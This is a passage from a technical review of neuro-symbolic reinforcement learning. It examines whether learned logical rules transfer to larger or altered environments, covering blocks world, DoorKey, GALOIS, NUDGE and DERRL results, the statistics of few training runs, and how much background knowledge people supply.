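In WaterWorld, the agent steers a ball around a box of moving coloured balls and must touch certain colours in order. The rules covered only one sequence, red then green. The harder tasks added blue then cyan, and later magenta then yellow, with no rules for either. With two sequences to complete, the sampling version did best, with a return close to 0.6, and the loss version did worse than ordinary PPO. With three, only the sampling version made real progress. Murari and colleagues say both methods consistently learn faster than PPO, but these results contradict that for the loss version.

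The ranking changed in OfficeWorld. When the task was to deliver both coffee and mail, the sampling version improved fastest but levelled off slightly above 0.65, while the loss version started slowly and finished highest. The loss version also finished highest when the agent had to patrol three rooms, but the rules already covered all three rooms, so that experiment tested guidance rather than transfer.

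### Useful guidance from faulty rules

The task of delivering coffee and mail also shows how far useful guidance can be from a correct policy. Both studies took its rules from a task with coffee only:

```
goto(X) ← coffee(X), not hasCoffee, not hittingDecoration
goto(X) ← office(X), hasCoffee, not hittingDecoration
```

An agent that followed these rules literally would fetch the coffee, walk to the office and stay there, earning nothing unless it happened to pass the mail on the way. The second rule makes it go to the office too early whenever it has coffee but no mail. Even so, the guided agent finished with the highest average return in the Q-learning study, and the sampling version learned fastest at first in the PPO study. Fetching the coffee is a large part of the task, and the network can learn the rest from the reward.

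Both studies present their methods as able to cope with imperfect rules. The methods do cope with rules that were right for a simpler task, but neither study tested deliberately wrong rules, such as one that picks up a key of the wrong colour.

Even rules like that might not lower the final return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to guide training, describes a method that applies advice directly to the choice of actions and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Under certain conditions, the agent still reaches an optimal policy when the advice is misleading. Murari and colleagues' sampling version also fades the rules out, so a high final return is poor evidence that the rules were right.

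Learning speed is not a much better test, because it depends heavily on how the agent uses the rules. Murari and colleagues also trained an agent with the same rules encoded as a reward machine, which gives extra reward for progress through the stages of a task. In DoorKey with four keys, that agent earned no reward throughout training, while the sampling version did well.

A correct rule can even slow learning down. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a version of Kangaroo without enemies, which their agent could learn almost perfectly without help. They then advised it to go up whenever it was on a ladder. This advice is sensible, since the joey is at the top, but it made learning much worse. Their method raised the estimated value of going up while on a ladder, so the agent learned to climb down in order to climb up again. The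 Q-learning version from 2026 should avoid this problem, because it rescales Q-values only to choose an action and does not change the network's training targets.

### Agreement with a trained agent

Researchers can also look for rules worth transferring by comparing candidate rules with a trained agent's actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (July 2026), Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues trained neural agents, recorded their states and actions, and searched for short rules that reproduced the actions. In one environment, a simulated warehouse, two agents carry requested shelves to delivery points and receive a reward of 1 for each delivery.

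They measure agreement by the activation rate. For an action a, this is

(times the agent took a and the rules derived a) / (times the agent took a)

If an agent loads a shelf 50 times and the rules derive "load" 40 of those times, the rate is 80%. For the rules as a whole, the rate rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Even in the warehouse where the agents trained, the rules did not account for most of the agents' behaviour.

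Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues took rules learned in one warehouse and computed their activation rate on recordings from others. The training warehouse was an 11 by 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of them on request at any time. One of the other warehouses had a single shelf on request at a time, and two had 80 shelves on a 20 by 10 grid. The rates generally fell, especially in the larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. The researchers therefore consider the loading rules good candidates for transfer.

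They may be right, but the activation rate is weak evidence because it ignores every case where the rules derive an action the agent did not take. A rule that derived "load" in every state would score 100% for loading, even though an agent that followed it would never move. Fidelity, which *ReShap* (2026) defines as the share of states in which the extracted policy and the original one choose the same action, avoids this problem.

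However, both measures compare the rules with an agent that may itself do badly in the new warehouse, and the recordings contain only the states that the agent reached. If the rules were in control, one wrong turn could lead to a part of the warehouse that the recordings hardly cover, and further mistakes could follow. Even perfect loading rules would earn no reward if the movement rules, which had lower activation rates, never brought an agent to the right shelf.

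The return earned by following the rules would reflect all of this. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues did not use the rules to control the agents, so nobody knows how many shelves the agents would deliver by following them.

### New rewards and new instructions

The position also allows for transferring something other than rules. Two studies from 2026 keep the environment's dynamics fixed and change only the task.

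Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, change the reward function. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what each action will lead to, so that an agent can plan or train on imagined episodes. It normally learns to predict rewards as well, which ties it to the training task. Tamassia and colleagues make their model predict a few symbols, such as the agent's coordinates, and then calculate the reward from these symbols with a formula that the user supplies:

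P(r | z) = Σₛ P(r | s) · P(s | z)

Here z is the model's internal state, s is a possible set of symbols and r is the reward. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the goal's column and 0.8 to its row, the probability of a reward is 0.72. To move the goal, the user replaces P(r | s) and keeps everything else. The new reward must depend on the same symbols as the old one.

The model was tested on mazes with four rooms, where the goal moved to the opposite room, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets. With no further training, planning succeeded in 75.6% of attempts when the model had received the correct symbols for every state during training, and in 69.6% when it had received them only in selected places, including the future goals. The same planner with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most failures probably came from the planner's limited search and not from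 the model. In the hardest task in the larger three-dimensional maze, neither version of the model led the agent to the goal.

DreamerV3, a purely neural world model, failed to adapt in almost every case, even after training on old experience relabelled with the new rewards. But it never received the correct symbols, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model's structure. The symbolic design did seem to help by itself, since a version without correct symbols succeeded in four of the five environments using the same relabelling as DreamerV3.

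In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. For example, the formula

¬lava U (egg ∧ (¬lava U door))

tells the agent to reach the egg and then the door without touching lava on the way. ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". Once the agent reaches the egg, a fixed algorithm shortens the formula to ¬lava U door. A neural policy then chooses an action from the image and whatever remains of the formula. The agent also learns to recognise the symbols in the images. The formula changes between training and test, while the dynamics, the kind of image and the set of symbols stay the same.

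Pannacci and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 formulae, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and -1 for violating the formula. In a grid world resembling Minecraft, the training formulae without avoidance had up to four sequences of up to five steps each. The agent's average reward was 0.999 on sequences of 15 steps and 1.000 on formulae with 12 sequences.

Avoidance was harder. When the agent had to keep away from one kind of object, going from at most three steps to five lowered its return from 0.990 to 0.767. The return of an agent given the correct symbols fell to 0.745, so recognising symbols was not the problem. In a second environment with continuous movement, every method failed to learn the avoidance tasks, although the network that recognised symbols was more than 95% accurate.

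Both studies show that an agent can reuse what it has learned when people can state the new task in familiar symbols. Neither shows that learned rules transfer, because a person writes the reward formula or the instruction, and the learned parts that carry over are neural networks.

### Separating speed from correctness

For rules that guide training, the missing evidence is a comparison of several agents in the same harder environment, with the same training budget.

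| Agent | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Transferred rules, no training | whether the rules already work there |
| Training without rules | how much the rules speed up learning |
| Training with transferred rules | the same, by comparison with the row above |
| Training with scrambled rules | whether any consistent push would help as much |
| Training that continues from the small task's network | whether rules carry over more than weights do |

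The scrambled rules would keep their conditions but lead to different actions, so that they applied as often as the original rules. An agent using only the transferred rules would need a fixed routine for walking, because goto(X) specifies a destination rather than a single step. It could act at random wherever no rule applied.

Both guidance studies compare guided agents with networks trained from scratch, although the rules came from earlier training on simpler tasks. Neither study includes an agent that continues from a network trained on the small task. In DoorKey, the agent sees a 7 by 7 area whatever the size of the grid, so a network trained on a small grid could continue training on a larger one. It might gain as much from its earlier training as the guided agents gained from the rules.

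OfficeWorld would also allow a more direct check because it is small enough for a planning algorithm to compute the best action in every state. Researchers could count how often each rule recommends that action. The rule that sends an agent carrying coffee to the office should recommend it often when the agent already has the mail and rarely when it does not. The two coffee rules would then probably earn almost no reward on their own but still speed up training more than scrambled rules would.

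## How far the tests went: the changes made and the runs behind them

Learned rules kept working when Jiang and Luo added a fifth block, but opinions differ on how much this shows. The case for rules is already good if an extra block or a wider grid is representative of the changes an agent will meet. But if lifted rules can handle such changes almost by construction, most of the question is still open. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many times researchers repeated the training, since one successful run may not be typical.

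### What can change between training and test

It helps to sort the tests by what the tester changes.

| What changes | Example | What a rule-based policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | the same four blocks in another arrangement | rules that suit states off the training route |
| Number of objects | a fifth block | variables instead of names |
| Grid size | 7 by 7 instead of 5 by 5 | background facts about the new edge |
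| Goal | put c on b instead of a on b | an atom that states the goal |
| Appearance | a red door turns blue | an encoder that still produces the same atoms |
| Dynamics | a wind starts to blow | rules that happen to suit the new effects of actions |
| Steps needed | the key lies outside its box | conditions that depend on the current state, not on a fixed order |

Formally, moving a key out of a box changes only the starting state of the Markov decision process, just as swapping two blocks does. It has its own row, the last one, because it changes the best sequence of actions, so a policy that has only memorised the old sequence will fail.

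Researchers change some of these things more often than others. Kirk and colleagues listed 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation in reinforcement learning. The starting state varies in 42 of them, the appearance in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. They explain that rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and that a new reward also requires some way of telling the agent about it.

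Changes of appearance are also rare in neural-symbolic work. Marconato and colleagues note that most studies use environments that supply symbols directly. If the agent receives atoms instead of images, repainting a door has no effect unless an atom encodes its colour.

Jiang and Luo did not test their rules under changed dynamics, although they had the environments to do so. They trained separate rules for a cliff-walking grid with wind and one without. Running the rules learned without wind in the windy grid would have taken almost no extra work. Those rules take the agent along the row just above the cliff, where gusts would limit its average return to about 0.34, less than half the optimum of 0.769. Having variables in the rules doesn't help here, because the rules contain nothing about where a move will take the agent.

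### Longer mazes in a text game

In *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021) tested a change of size in a text game rather than the usual grids. The agent reads a description of a room and types two-word commands to find a coin. A game's level is the smallest number of steps to the coin's room. The agent trained on 50 games at level 5 and was tested on 50 unseen games at levels 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

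A converter turns each description into 26 true-or-false facts. They record which of five things the agent has found, which of the four directions it has visited and which direction it first came from, along with the negation of each. The policy is a Logical Neural Network, whose units compute soft versions of "and", "or" and "not", so people can read rules from the connections with large weights. Under the learned rules, the agent takes the coin if it finds one, goes through an exit it has not tried, and goes back the way it came when it has tried them all. This is a standard way to search a maze without loops, and it works for mazes of any size.

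The table gives average rewards on unseen games of the hardest type, where 1 means the agent always finds the coin. An epoch is one round of training.

| Agent | Input | After 100 epochs | After 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with memory | text | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Neural Logic Machine | facts | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Plain network | facts | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Logical Neural Network | facts | 0.95 | 1.00 |

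In the end, the plain network did almost as well as the rules. On the easiest games, every agent that received the facts eventually found every coin in 15.0 steps on average, which equals the average of the five levels. The rules' clear advantage was therefore faster learning. Much of the agents' success also came from the facts about visited directions, because these gave every agent a record of where it had been, and the number of facts stayed the same in a larger maze.

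### More blocks, new goals and more junctions

Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, tried a wider range of changes than anyone else discussed here. Their system, DERRL, searches for rules differently from Jiang and Luo's. For each action, a small neural network gives every possible atom a probability of belonging to the body of the rule. A rule with n atoms in its body then has the value

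max(0, Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ − n + 1)

where wⱼ is the probability of atom j, and yⱼ is 1 if the atom is true and 0 if not. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the value is 0.5 when both atoms are true and 0 when either is false. If there are m possible atoms, this design needs 2m trainable numbers, while giving a weight to every pair of atoms takes m(m − 1)/2.

The tests used five environments. In the Countdown Game, the agent adds numbers from a stack to a running total, or subtracts them, to reach a target. In Blocks World, it trains with three blocks and has to put block a on block b. In DoorKey, it needs the key that matches a door. In Traffic, agents control the lights at road junctions and lose reward for queues, so the best possible score is about 0. In Gridworld, an agent walks around two obstacles to a goal. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes and three training runs, alongside those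 for Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), a graph network and a plain network.

| Environment | Version | Random | Plain network | Graph network | NLRL | DERRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | training | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | longer stacks | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | new target | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| | new starting stack | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
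| Blocks World | training | -0.18 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | new arrangement | -0.18 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| | different number of blocks | -0.22 | -0.21 | -0.20 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| | different number of stacks | -0.18 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| | new goal | -0.18 | -0.18 | -0.18 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| DoorKey | training | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| | more keys and doors | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
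| Traffic | training, 5 junctions | -1.54 | -0.95 | -0.90 | -0.91 | -0.76 |
| | 8 junctions | -2.17 | -1.75 | -1.45 | -1.28 | -1.02 |
| Gridworld | training | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | 3 or 4 obstacles | -0.15 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| | new start and goal | -0.70 | -0.61 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Outside Traffic, DERRL's score never fell by more than 0.05. In Traffic, every method scored worse on the larger road network, so the comparison with random play is more useful. Relative to random play, DERRL's rules reduced the penalty by 51% with five junctions and 53% with eight, while the plain network's reduction fell from 38% to 19%. The graph network did as well as the rules in the Countdown Game but no better than random play on the new block goal.

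The NLRL column is the most revealing. In Blocks World, its rules matched DERRL's in training and then fell to 0.51 when the number of blocks changed, which is the change that lifted rules should handle best. DERRL had learned

```
move(X,Y) ← top(X), on(X,Z), isFloor(Y)
move(X,Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goalOn(X,Y)
```

Different variables must stand for different objects in DERRL, so Z cannot be the floor when Y is. The first rule therefore moves only blocks that stand on other blocks. The second puts a block on its goal once both are clear. NLRL's version of the second rule was

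```
move(X,Y) ← top(X), goalOn(X,Y)
```

The rule does not check that the destination is clear, and Hazra and De Raedt report that the policy fails when b is below a. Yet the rule is lifted and short, and it performs just as well in training. Researchers who propose a new method may not tune the old one as carefully, and Jiang and Luo had obtained near-optimal returns with extra blocks on a similar task. Even so, the result shows that two sets of lifted rules can have the same training return but transfer very differently.

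Hazra and De Raedt also experimented with a Countdown Game in which 10% of actions had no effect. They trained agents in that version, so the results show that the method tolerates noise, but not that its rules still work when the dynamics change.

### New colours and more enemies

Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, which uses a trained neural policy to find its rules. The search starts with very simple rules, adds one atom at a time and keeps the candidates that agree best with the network. Rule R receives the score

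(1/N) Σₛ π_net(s) · π_R(s)

The product is large when the network and the rule give high values to the same actions in state s. N grows with how often the rule's conditions hold, so a rule doesn't score well just because it applies almost everywhere. The system then learns weights for the remaining rules from reward. Scoring rules this way avoids testing every rule that fits a template, but a shortcut learned by the network could also give a bad rule a high score.

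The researchers altered three small games and compared NUDGE with PPO, a neural agent. Both received descriptions of objects instead of images. In GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door without touching an enemy. The altered version has a larger world and five enemies. NUDGE's score dropped from 17.9 to 3.6, while PPO scored -20.9 and random play -22.5. NUDGE kept about two thirds of its lead over random play. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the drop to five enemies being harder to avoid. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a score from an agent trained on the altered game.

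In Loot, the agent collects keys and opens chests, and the altered version gives the chests new colours. NUDGE scored 5.6, almost the same as before, while PPO scored 0.8, close to random play. NUDGE's rules for Loot refer to keys, doors, positions and whether the agent has the key, but not to colour, so the change did not affect anything they depend on.

In the remaining test, the researchers edited the agent's rules to suit the altered game, so it is not zero-shot transfer in the usual sense. In the original game, 3Fishes, the agent eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one. In the altered version all the fish are the same size, and their colour determines which one is safe to eat. The researchers replaced the predicate for "bigger" with one for "same colour", and NUDGE then scored 3.6, more than in the original game. PPO scored -0.4, but it had been given no information about what the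 colours meant. The test shows that people can quickly repair readable rules, which is an advantage, but the researchers supplied the knowledge of what had changed.

### When the task needs different steps

*GALOIS* is the only one of these studies in which the rules had to cope, without help, with a task that had a different solution. Cao and colleagues wrote the outline of a program with three gaps, and the system learned rules to fill them: where to go next, how to walk there and what to do on arrival. In BoxKey, where the key is in a box, the learned rules for choosing a destination amount to this:

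```
go to the box   ← agent has no key, no key is visible
go to the key   ← agent has no key, a key is visible
go to the door  ← agent has a key, the door is closed
go to the goal  ← agent has a key, the door is open
```

These rules don't specify the order of the steps. The order follows from the state, because opening the box reveals a key and picking up the key changes what the agent has. If the key starts outside the box, the first rule never applies and the agent goes straight to the key. In UnlockPickup, the agent normally fetches a key, opens a door, drops the key and picks up a box. When the door is already open and there is no key, only the rule for going to the box applies.

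Cao and colleagues compared this with a program that lists the steps in a fixed order: open the box, get the key, open the door, go to the goal. To save time, they supplied the program themselves instead of having it learned, and they regard its score as an upper limit for that method. When the key is outside the box, the program still sends the agent to the box first, so the agent wastes steps walking there and opening it. The table also includes h-DQN, a neural agent that chooses among the same destinations.

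| Policy | BoxKey, training | Key outside the box | UnlockPickup, training | No key, open door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Fixed-order program | 0.949 | 0.119 | 0.813 | 0.000 |
| h-DQN | 0.541 | 0.476 | 0.824 | 0.434 |

The score of 0 occurs because the program begins by looking for a key that does not exist. The 0.119 is harder to explain, since wasted steps should lower the score only slightly: the same program also walked to the box in training and scored 0.949. It probably got stuck in most episodes, perhaps by looking for the key where the box had been. The rules did much better than the fixed order. The comparison with h-DQN is less one-sided, because that agent was weak in BoxKey from the start and lost only 0.065 when the key moved.

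Both changes removed steps from the task. An added step is harder for rules to handle, because they may not cover it. Rules learned in DoorKey, where the key lies in the open, do not include opening a box. When Cao and colleagues reused these rules in BoxKey, they kept training the system so that it could learn the missing step, and it learned faster than it did from scratch.

They also describe a learned rule that does harm in a similar environment. BoxKey and UnlockPickup both have a grid, a key, a door and a box. In BoxKey, an agent that reaches the box without a key should open it. In UnlockPickup, the agent has to pick up the box, and a box disappears when the agent opens it, so transferring the BoxKey rule unchanged would make the task impossible to complete. Further training corrected this, and a person could also delete the rule.

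### The tests side by side

| Study | Training | Altered environment | Type of change | Result for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Luo | 4 blocks; 5 by 5 grid | new starts, up to 7 blocks, up to 7 by 7 | start, objects, grid size | close to optimal in most tests without wind, less reliable with it |
| Kimura and colleagues | text games at level 5 | new games up to level 25 | start, maze size | found every coin |
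| Cao and colleagues | 6 by 6 or 8 by 8 grids | up to 20 by 20 | grid size | no loss in three tasks, a drop from 0.663 to 0.519 in the fourth |
| Cao and colleagues | BoxKey, UnlockPickup | key outside the box; no key and an open door | steps needed | no loss |
| Delfosse and colleagues | GetOut | larger world, five enemies | objects, size | 17.9 to 3.6 |
| Delfosse and colleagues | Loot | new colours | appearance | almost no loss |
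| Delfosse and colleagues | 3Fishes | colour matters instead of size | goal | higher score, after people edited the rules |
| Hazra and De Raedt | 3 blocks, one goal | new arrangements, numbers and goals | start, objects, goal | 0.97 to between 0.92 and 0.97 |
| Hazra and De Raedt | 5 junctions | 8 junctions | objects | same lead over random play |

Three of the five studies test more than new starts and sizes, but none changes the dynamics after training. Their other changes are also milder than they sound. The agent received the new block goal as an atom its rules already used, no Loot rule depended on colour, and people rewrote the rules for 3Fishes. The only other changes were to two tasks in *GALOIS*, both of which became shorter.

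Other work has mostly stayed within the same limits. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reused the block tests with five, six and seven blocks, and its rules scored 0.917, 0.878 and 0.826 on the stacking task. In 2026, Tamassia and colleagues changed the reward function, but only to functions of the same symbols. Veronese and colleagues transferred rules to harder tasks but continued training on those tasks, and Murari and colleagues left zero-shot generalisation to future work.

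### Why the changes stay small

A rule can only use the predicates that the state encoder supplies, so those predicates have to cover whatever the test changes. If some blocks became too heavy to lift and no predicate recorded weight, no rule could tell the heavy blocks from the others. Such a test would mostly measure what the experimenter had left out of the predicates. *GALOIS* also needs someone to prepare the conversion from images to atoms for each new domain, which makes it tempting to keep testing in the same domain.

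Researchers can also calculate the best return in a small environment, as Jiang and Luo did with value iteration. That method stores a value for every state, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. If the order of the columns is ignored, four blocks have 73 arrangements, seven have 37,633 and ten have about 59 million. Finding the shortest plan to an arbitrary goal arrangement is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of blocks grows.

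This explains only part of the caution. In UNSTACK, the optimum can be found by counting the blocks that have to move, and researchers can measure success without knowing the optimum. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) tested a neural policy trained on five blocks. It reported how close the plans were to optimal only for up to ten blocks, but counted solved problems for up to 30. The policy solved 98% of the problems with ten blocks, 78% with 20 and 54% with 30. A test that stopped at seven blocks, like the 2019 one, would have missed nearly all of this decline.

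The other obstacle is that training can be slow and difficult. Hazra and De Raedt found that an episode took about ten times as long with NLRL as with their own system, and that NLRL's huge number of candidate rules limited its learning in DoorKey and Traffic. Training the 2020 graph network directly on ten blocks failed altogether. Zimmer and colleagues needed gradually harder lessons for their more complex tasks, but found that learning each lesson conflicted with settling on a readable policy that generalises. If a method can barely learn in a large environment, researchers will train it in a small one, and they will have no score from an agent trained in the large one to compare with the transferred rules' score.

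### How far is far?

Changes within a single row of the classification are easy to compare, since seven blocks are further from four than five are. There is no agreed way to compare changes in different rows. Enlarging a grid from 8 by 8 to 20 by 20 gives it more than six times as many squares, while moving a key out of a box alters one object. Yet PPO with atoms scored 0.874 on the largest BoxKey grid and only 0.126 when the key was moved. The change that looks smaller affected that policy more, but the order could be reversed for a policy that depends on grid coordinates. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any single measure of progress could cover all such problems.

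Without such a measure, "sufficiently similar" can end up describing any environment where the rules worked. The 20 by 20 grid would then qualify, but UnlockPickup would not, because the rule for opening boxes does harm there.

Researchers could prevent this by describing the whole family of environments before training. For DoorKey, that family might include every grid up to 20 by 20, with the door open or closed, the key on the floor or in a box, and up to three other boxes. They would then draw the tests from it at random, and any failure would count.

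### One policy tested 500 times

How many times the researchers trained each system matters as much as what they tested it on. For each task, Jiang and Luo published a comparison of one set of rules, from the first training run, with the best of five networks. They say the rules performed stably across different random seeds, but give no figures.

The network was chosen as the best of five runs by training return, which did not necessarily give it an advantage in the transfer tests. It was optimal in training on all three block tasks, so other runs may have tied with it, and training return does not show which of them would have transferred best.

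The 500 test episodes don't make up for this. If researchers train a method n times and test each policy for m episodes, the variance of the average is

σ²_run / n + σ²_episode / (n · m)

Here σ_run is the spread between the true average returns of different trained policies, and σ_episode is the spread between episodes played by the same policy. Playing more episodes shrinks only the second term. In UNSTACK with seven blocks, the episodes played reduce the uncertainty about the one policy's average return to less than 0.001. But with only one run (n = 1), σ²_run remains in full and can't be estimated.

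Runs that look the same in training can perform very differently on a different grid. In DoorKey, h-DQN with raw inputs scored 0.979 on the training grid, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On a 10 by 10 grid it scored 0.452, with a standard deviation of 0.496, which is close to the maximum possible for scores in this range. If these figures describe the spread over the five training runs, some agents transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

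Dong and colleagues tested one trained Neural Logic Machine on 100,000 random blocks-world problems, and it solved every one. That is excellent evidence that this network is reliable. But only four of their ten training runs had passed the final exam, so someone who trained a new network would have had no reason to expect the same reliability.

### What a handful of runs can rule out

Suppose one of a method's five training runs produces a policy that fails to transfer. The natural estimate of the failure rate is 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. There would be about a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one failure in five runs if the true rate were 72%, and about the same chance of seeing at least one if it were 0.5%.

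When no run fails, the interval starts at 0 and its upper end p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

For 30 runs this gives p = 0.116, or about 12%.

| Training runs | Runs that fail | 95% interval for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% to 71% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% to 12% |

The first row describes the published 2019 rules. DERRL had three runs, and its averages in Blocks World are so high that none of the three can have failed badly. *GALOIS* and the text-game agent had five runs each, with no sign of a failure in the tests where they scored close to 1. But five runs without a failure cannot rule out that a method fails half the time. Researchers would need 72 runs without a failure to bring the upper end of the failure-rate range down to 5%.

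These intervals hold only if the researchers count every run. The 2020 graph-network study tested only the best of eight runs on other numbers of blocks. Even if half of all runs failed, the chance of at least one success in eight would be more than 99%, so the best run shows what the method can achieve but not how often.

For learned rules, a difference between runs can be as small as one condition. Cao and colleagues print two versions of the rule that sends the DoorKey agent to the key:

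```
go to the key ← agent has no key, the door is closed
go to the key ← agent has no key, a key is visible
```

In training, an agent without a key always faces a closed door and a visible key, so the two rules produce the same behaviour and earn the same return. If the door is already open, the second version sends the agent to the key and then to the goal, because the rule for going to the goal requires a key. Under the first version, no rule gives the agent a destination. The researchers could not distinguish these two policies by testing on larger grids, however many times they repeated the test.

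## How much people supply before learning starts

The two versions of the DoorKey rule differ in one condition, and both conditions use predicates that people defined before training. The agent learned which predicate to use, but it could not have learned a rule about visible keys without a predicate for them. Researchers therefore disagree about where the generality of learned rules comes from. Supporters of rule learning credit the learning method, while sceptics suspect that most of the generality comes from the predicates, facts and rule forms that the experimenter provided.

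### What Jiang and Luo's system receives

Jiang and Luo wanted to show that their system needs only "minimal background knowledge", and it does need less than earlier relational learners. It started without a way to count blocks or a definition of one block being above another, but people wrote its state encoder, background facts and rule templates.

The encoder for the blocks world describes each state with two predicates, on and top. Jiang and Luo had to supply top because Datalog, the logic language they use, has no "not". No rule can define a top block as one with nothing on it, so the agent could not have invented the concept. The learned stacking rules depend on top because pred1 uses it to check that a block is free.

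In their discussion of related work, Jiang and Luo write that all their tasks used the same templates, but the templates for actions differed. For STACK and UNSTACK, they allowed one rule for move, with one extra variable. For ON, they allowed two, one with an extra variable and one without. The two rules plausibly reflect the two kinds of move the task needs, clearing blocks out of the way and putting the right block on its goal.

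They argue that this takes little knowledge of the task, because an exhaustive search can find a good template. The range is small. Each template has zero, one or two extra variables and either allows invented predicates or doesn't, which gives six templates for one rule and 21 combinations for two.

### Where the edge of the grid comes from

The background facts matter most when the environment changes. In cliff-walking, current(X,Y) means that the agent is in column X and row Y, counting from 0 at the bottom left. Apart from a rule for moving left that can never apply, Jiang and Luo's system learned these rules:

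```
0.982  up()     ← current(X,Y), zero(Y)
0.990  right()  ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y)
0.561  down()   ← pred(X), last(X)
0.411  down()   ← current(X,Y), last(X)
0.988  pred(X)  ← zero(Y), current(X,Z)
```

The agent goes up from the bottom row, right in any other row and down in the last column. (Pred(X) only picks out the agent's current column, so the two rules for down mean the same thing.)

None of these rules contains the size of the grid. For the 6 by 6 test, the experimenter has to replace last(4) with last(5) and add succ(4,5), which places 5 after 4 in the order. The fact last(5) is essential, but succ(4,5) makes a difference only in the new top row, because the rules use the order only to check that there is a row below the agent.

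If the experimenter enlarged the grid but left last(4) in place, the rules would give moving down a value of about 0.97 and moving right 0.99 when the agent reached column 4. About half the time, the agent would step down into the cliff. Otherwise it would continue to column 5, where no strong rule selects moving down, and would usually push against the wall until time ran out. The average return would be about -1, instead of the 0.841 that Jiang and Luo measured.

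Supplying last(5) is fair, because any agent needs some way to find the edge, and a short program could read the width from a map of the grid and write the fact automatically. But although the agent learned to go down at the edge, part of the adaptation to the larger grid happens in the encoder and the background facts, which supply the edge's location.

People need to supply less for the blocks world. If they add a fifth block, the encoder lists its atoms in the same way as the others, and isFloor(floor) doesn't change. The successful tests with more blocks are therefore better evidence than the tests on larger grids that the system learned rules that generalise.

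### Building candidate rules from states

If much of the generality comes from templates, a system without them should transfer less well. *Preliminary Results on a State-Driven Method for Rule Construction* (Beretta, Monica and Bergenti, 2023) comes closest to testing this. Its system, State-Driven Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning, keeps Jiang and Luo's encoder and background facts but builds candidate rules from the environment's states instead of from templates. This requires a complete list of the possible states.

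The program first splits the atoms of a state into groups. Two atoms belong to the same group if they share a constant (a named object or a number) or if a chain of other atoms connects them. The program then pairs each group with each action and adds the background facts about any constants the two share. For each remaining constant, it builds a separate rule by turning the other remaining constants into variables, adding the background facts about that constant, and then turning everything else into variables.

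In cliff-walking, a state is a single atom, such as current(2,1), and the actions contain no constants. Take the action right() and the column number, 2. The program replaces the row number with X and adds the two facts that mention 2:

current(2,X), succ(1,2), succ(2,3)

It then replaces the remaining numbers, always using the same variable for the same number:

right() ← current(Y,X), succ(Z,Y), succ(Y,M)

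Under this rule, the agent goes right if its column is neither the first nor the last. Column 3 produces the same rule, so the program keeps only one copy.

A number can be the smallest, the largest or somewhere in between. A rule can test the column, the row, or both at once when they are equal. That makes nine possible rule bodies and, with four actions, 36 candidate rules, the number Beretta and colleagues report. Jiang and Luo's templates generate 2,813 candidates for the same task.

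| | Templates | State-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules in cliff-walking | 2,813 | 36 |
| Training time | about 10 days | under 2 hours |
| Memory | about 17 GB | about 1.6 GB |

Beretta and colleagues made these measurements, but Jiang and Luo reported using less than 10 GB in all their experiments, so the memory saving may depend on the set-up. Part of the saving also comes from using a single round of deduction, since the new system invents no predicates. Even so, an exhaustive search for templates would be slow. Trying all six templates for one rule, at ten days each, would take two months on one machine.

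The body of each new candidate rule includes every background fact about the chosen number, so no single candidate can cover every row except the bottom one. Jiang and Luo's system did this with one rule, but the best run had to learn two, one for the middle rows and one for the top row.

### A weight that must always be 1

Jiang and Luo's softmax makes the candidates for one rule compete until a single one dominates. Beretta and colleagues needed to let several rules for the same action have high weights, so they replaced it with

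wⱼ = (max(v) − vⱼ) / (max(v) − min(v))

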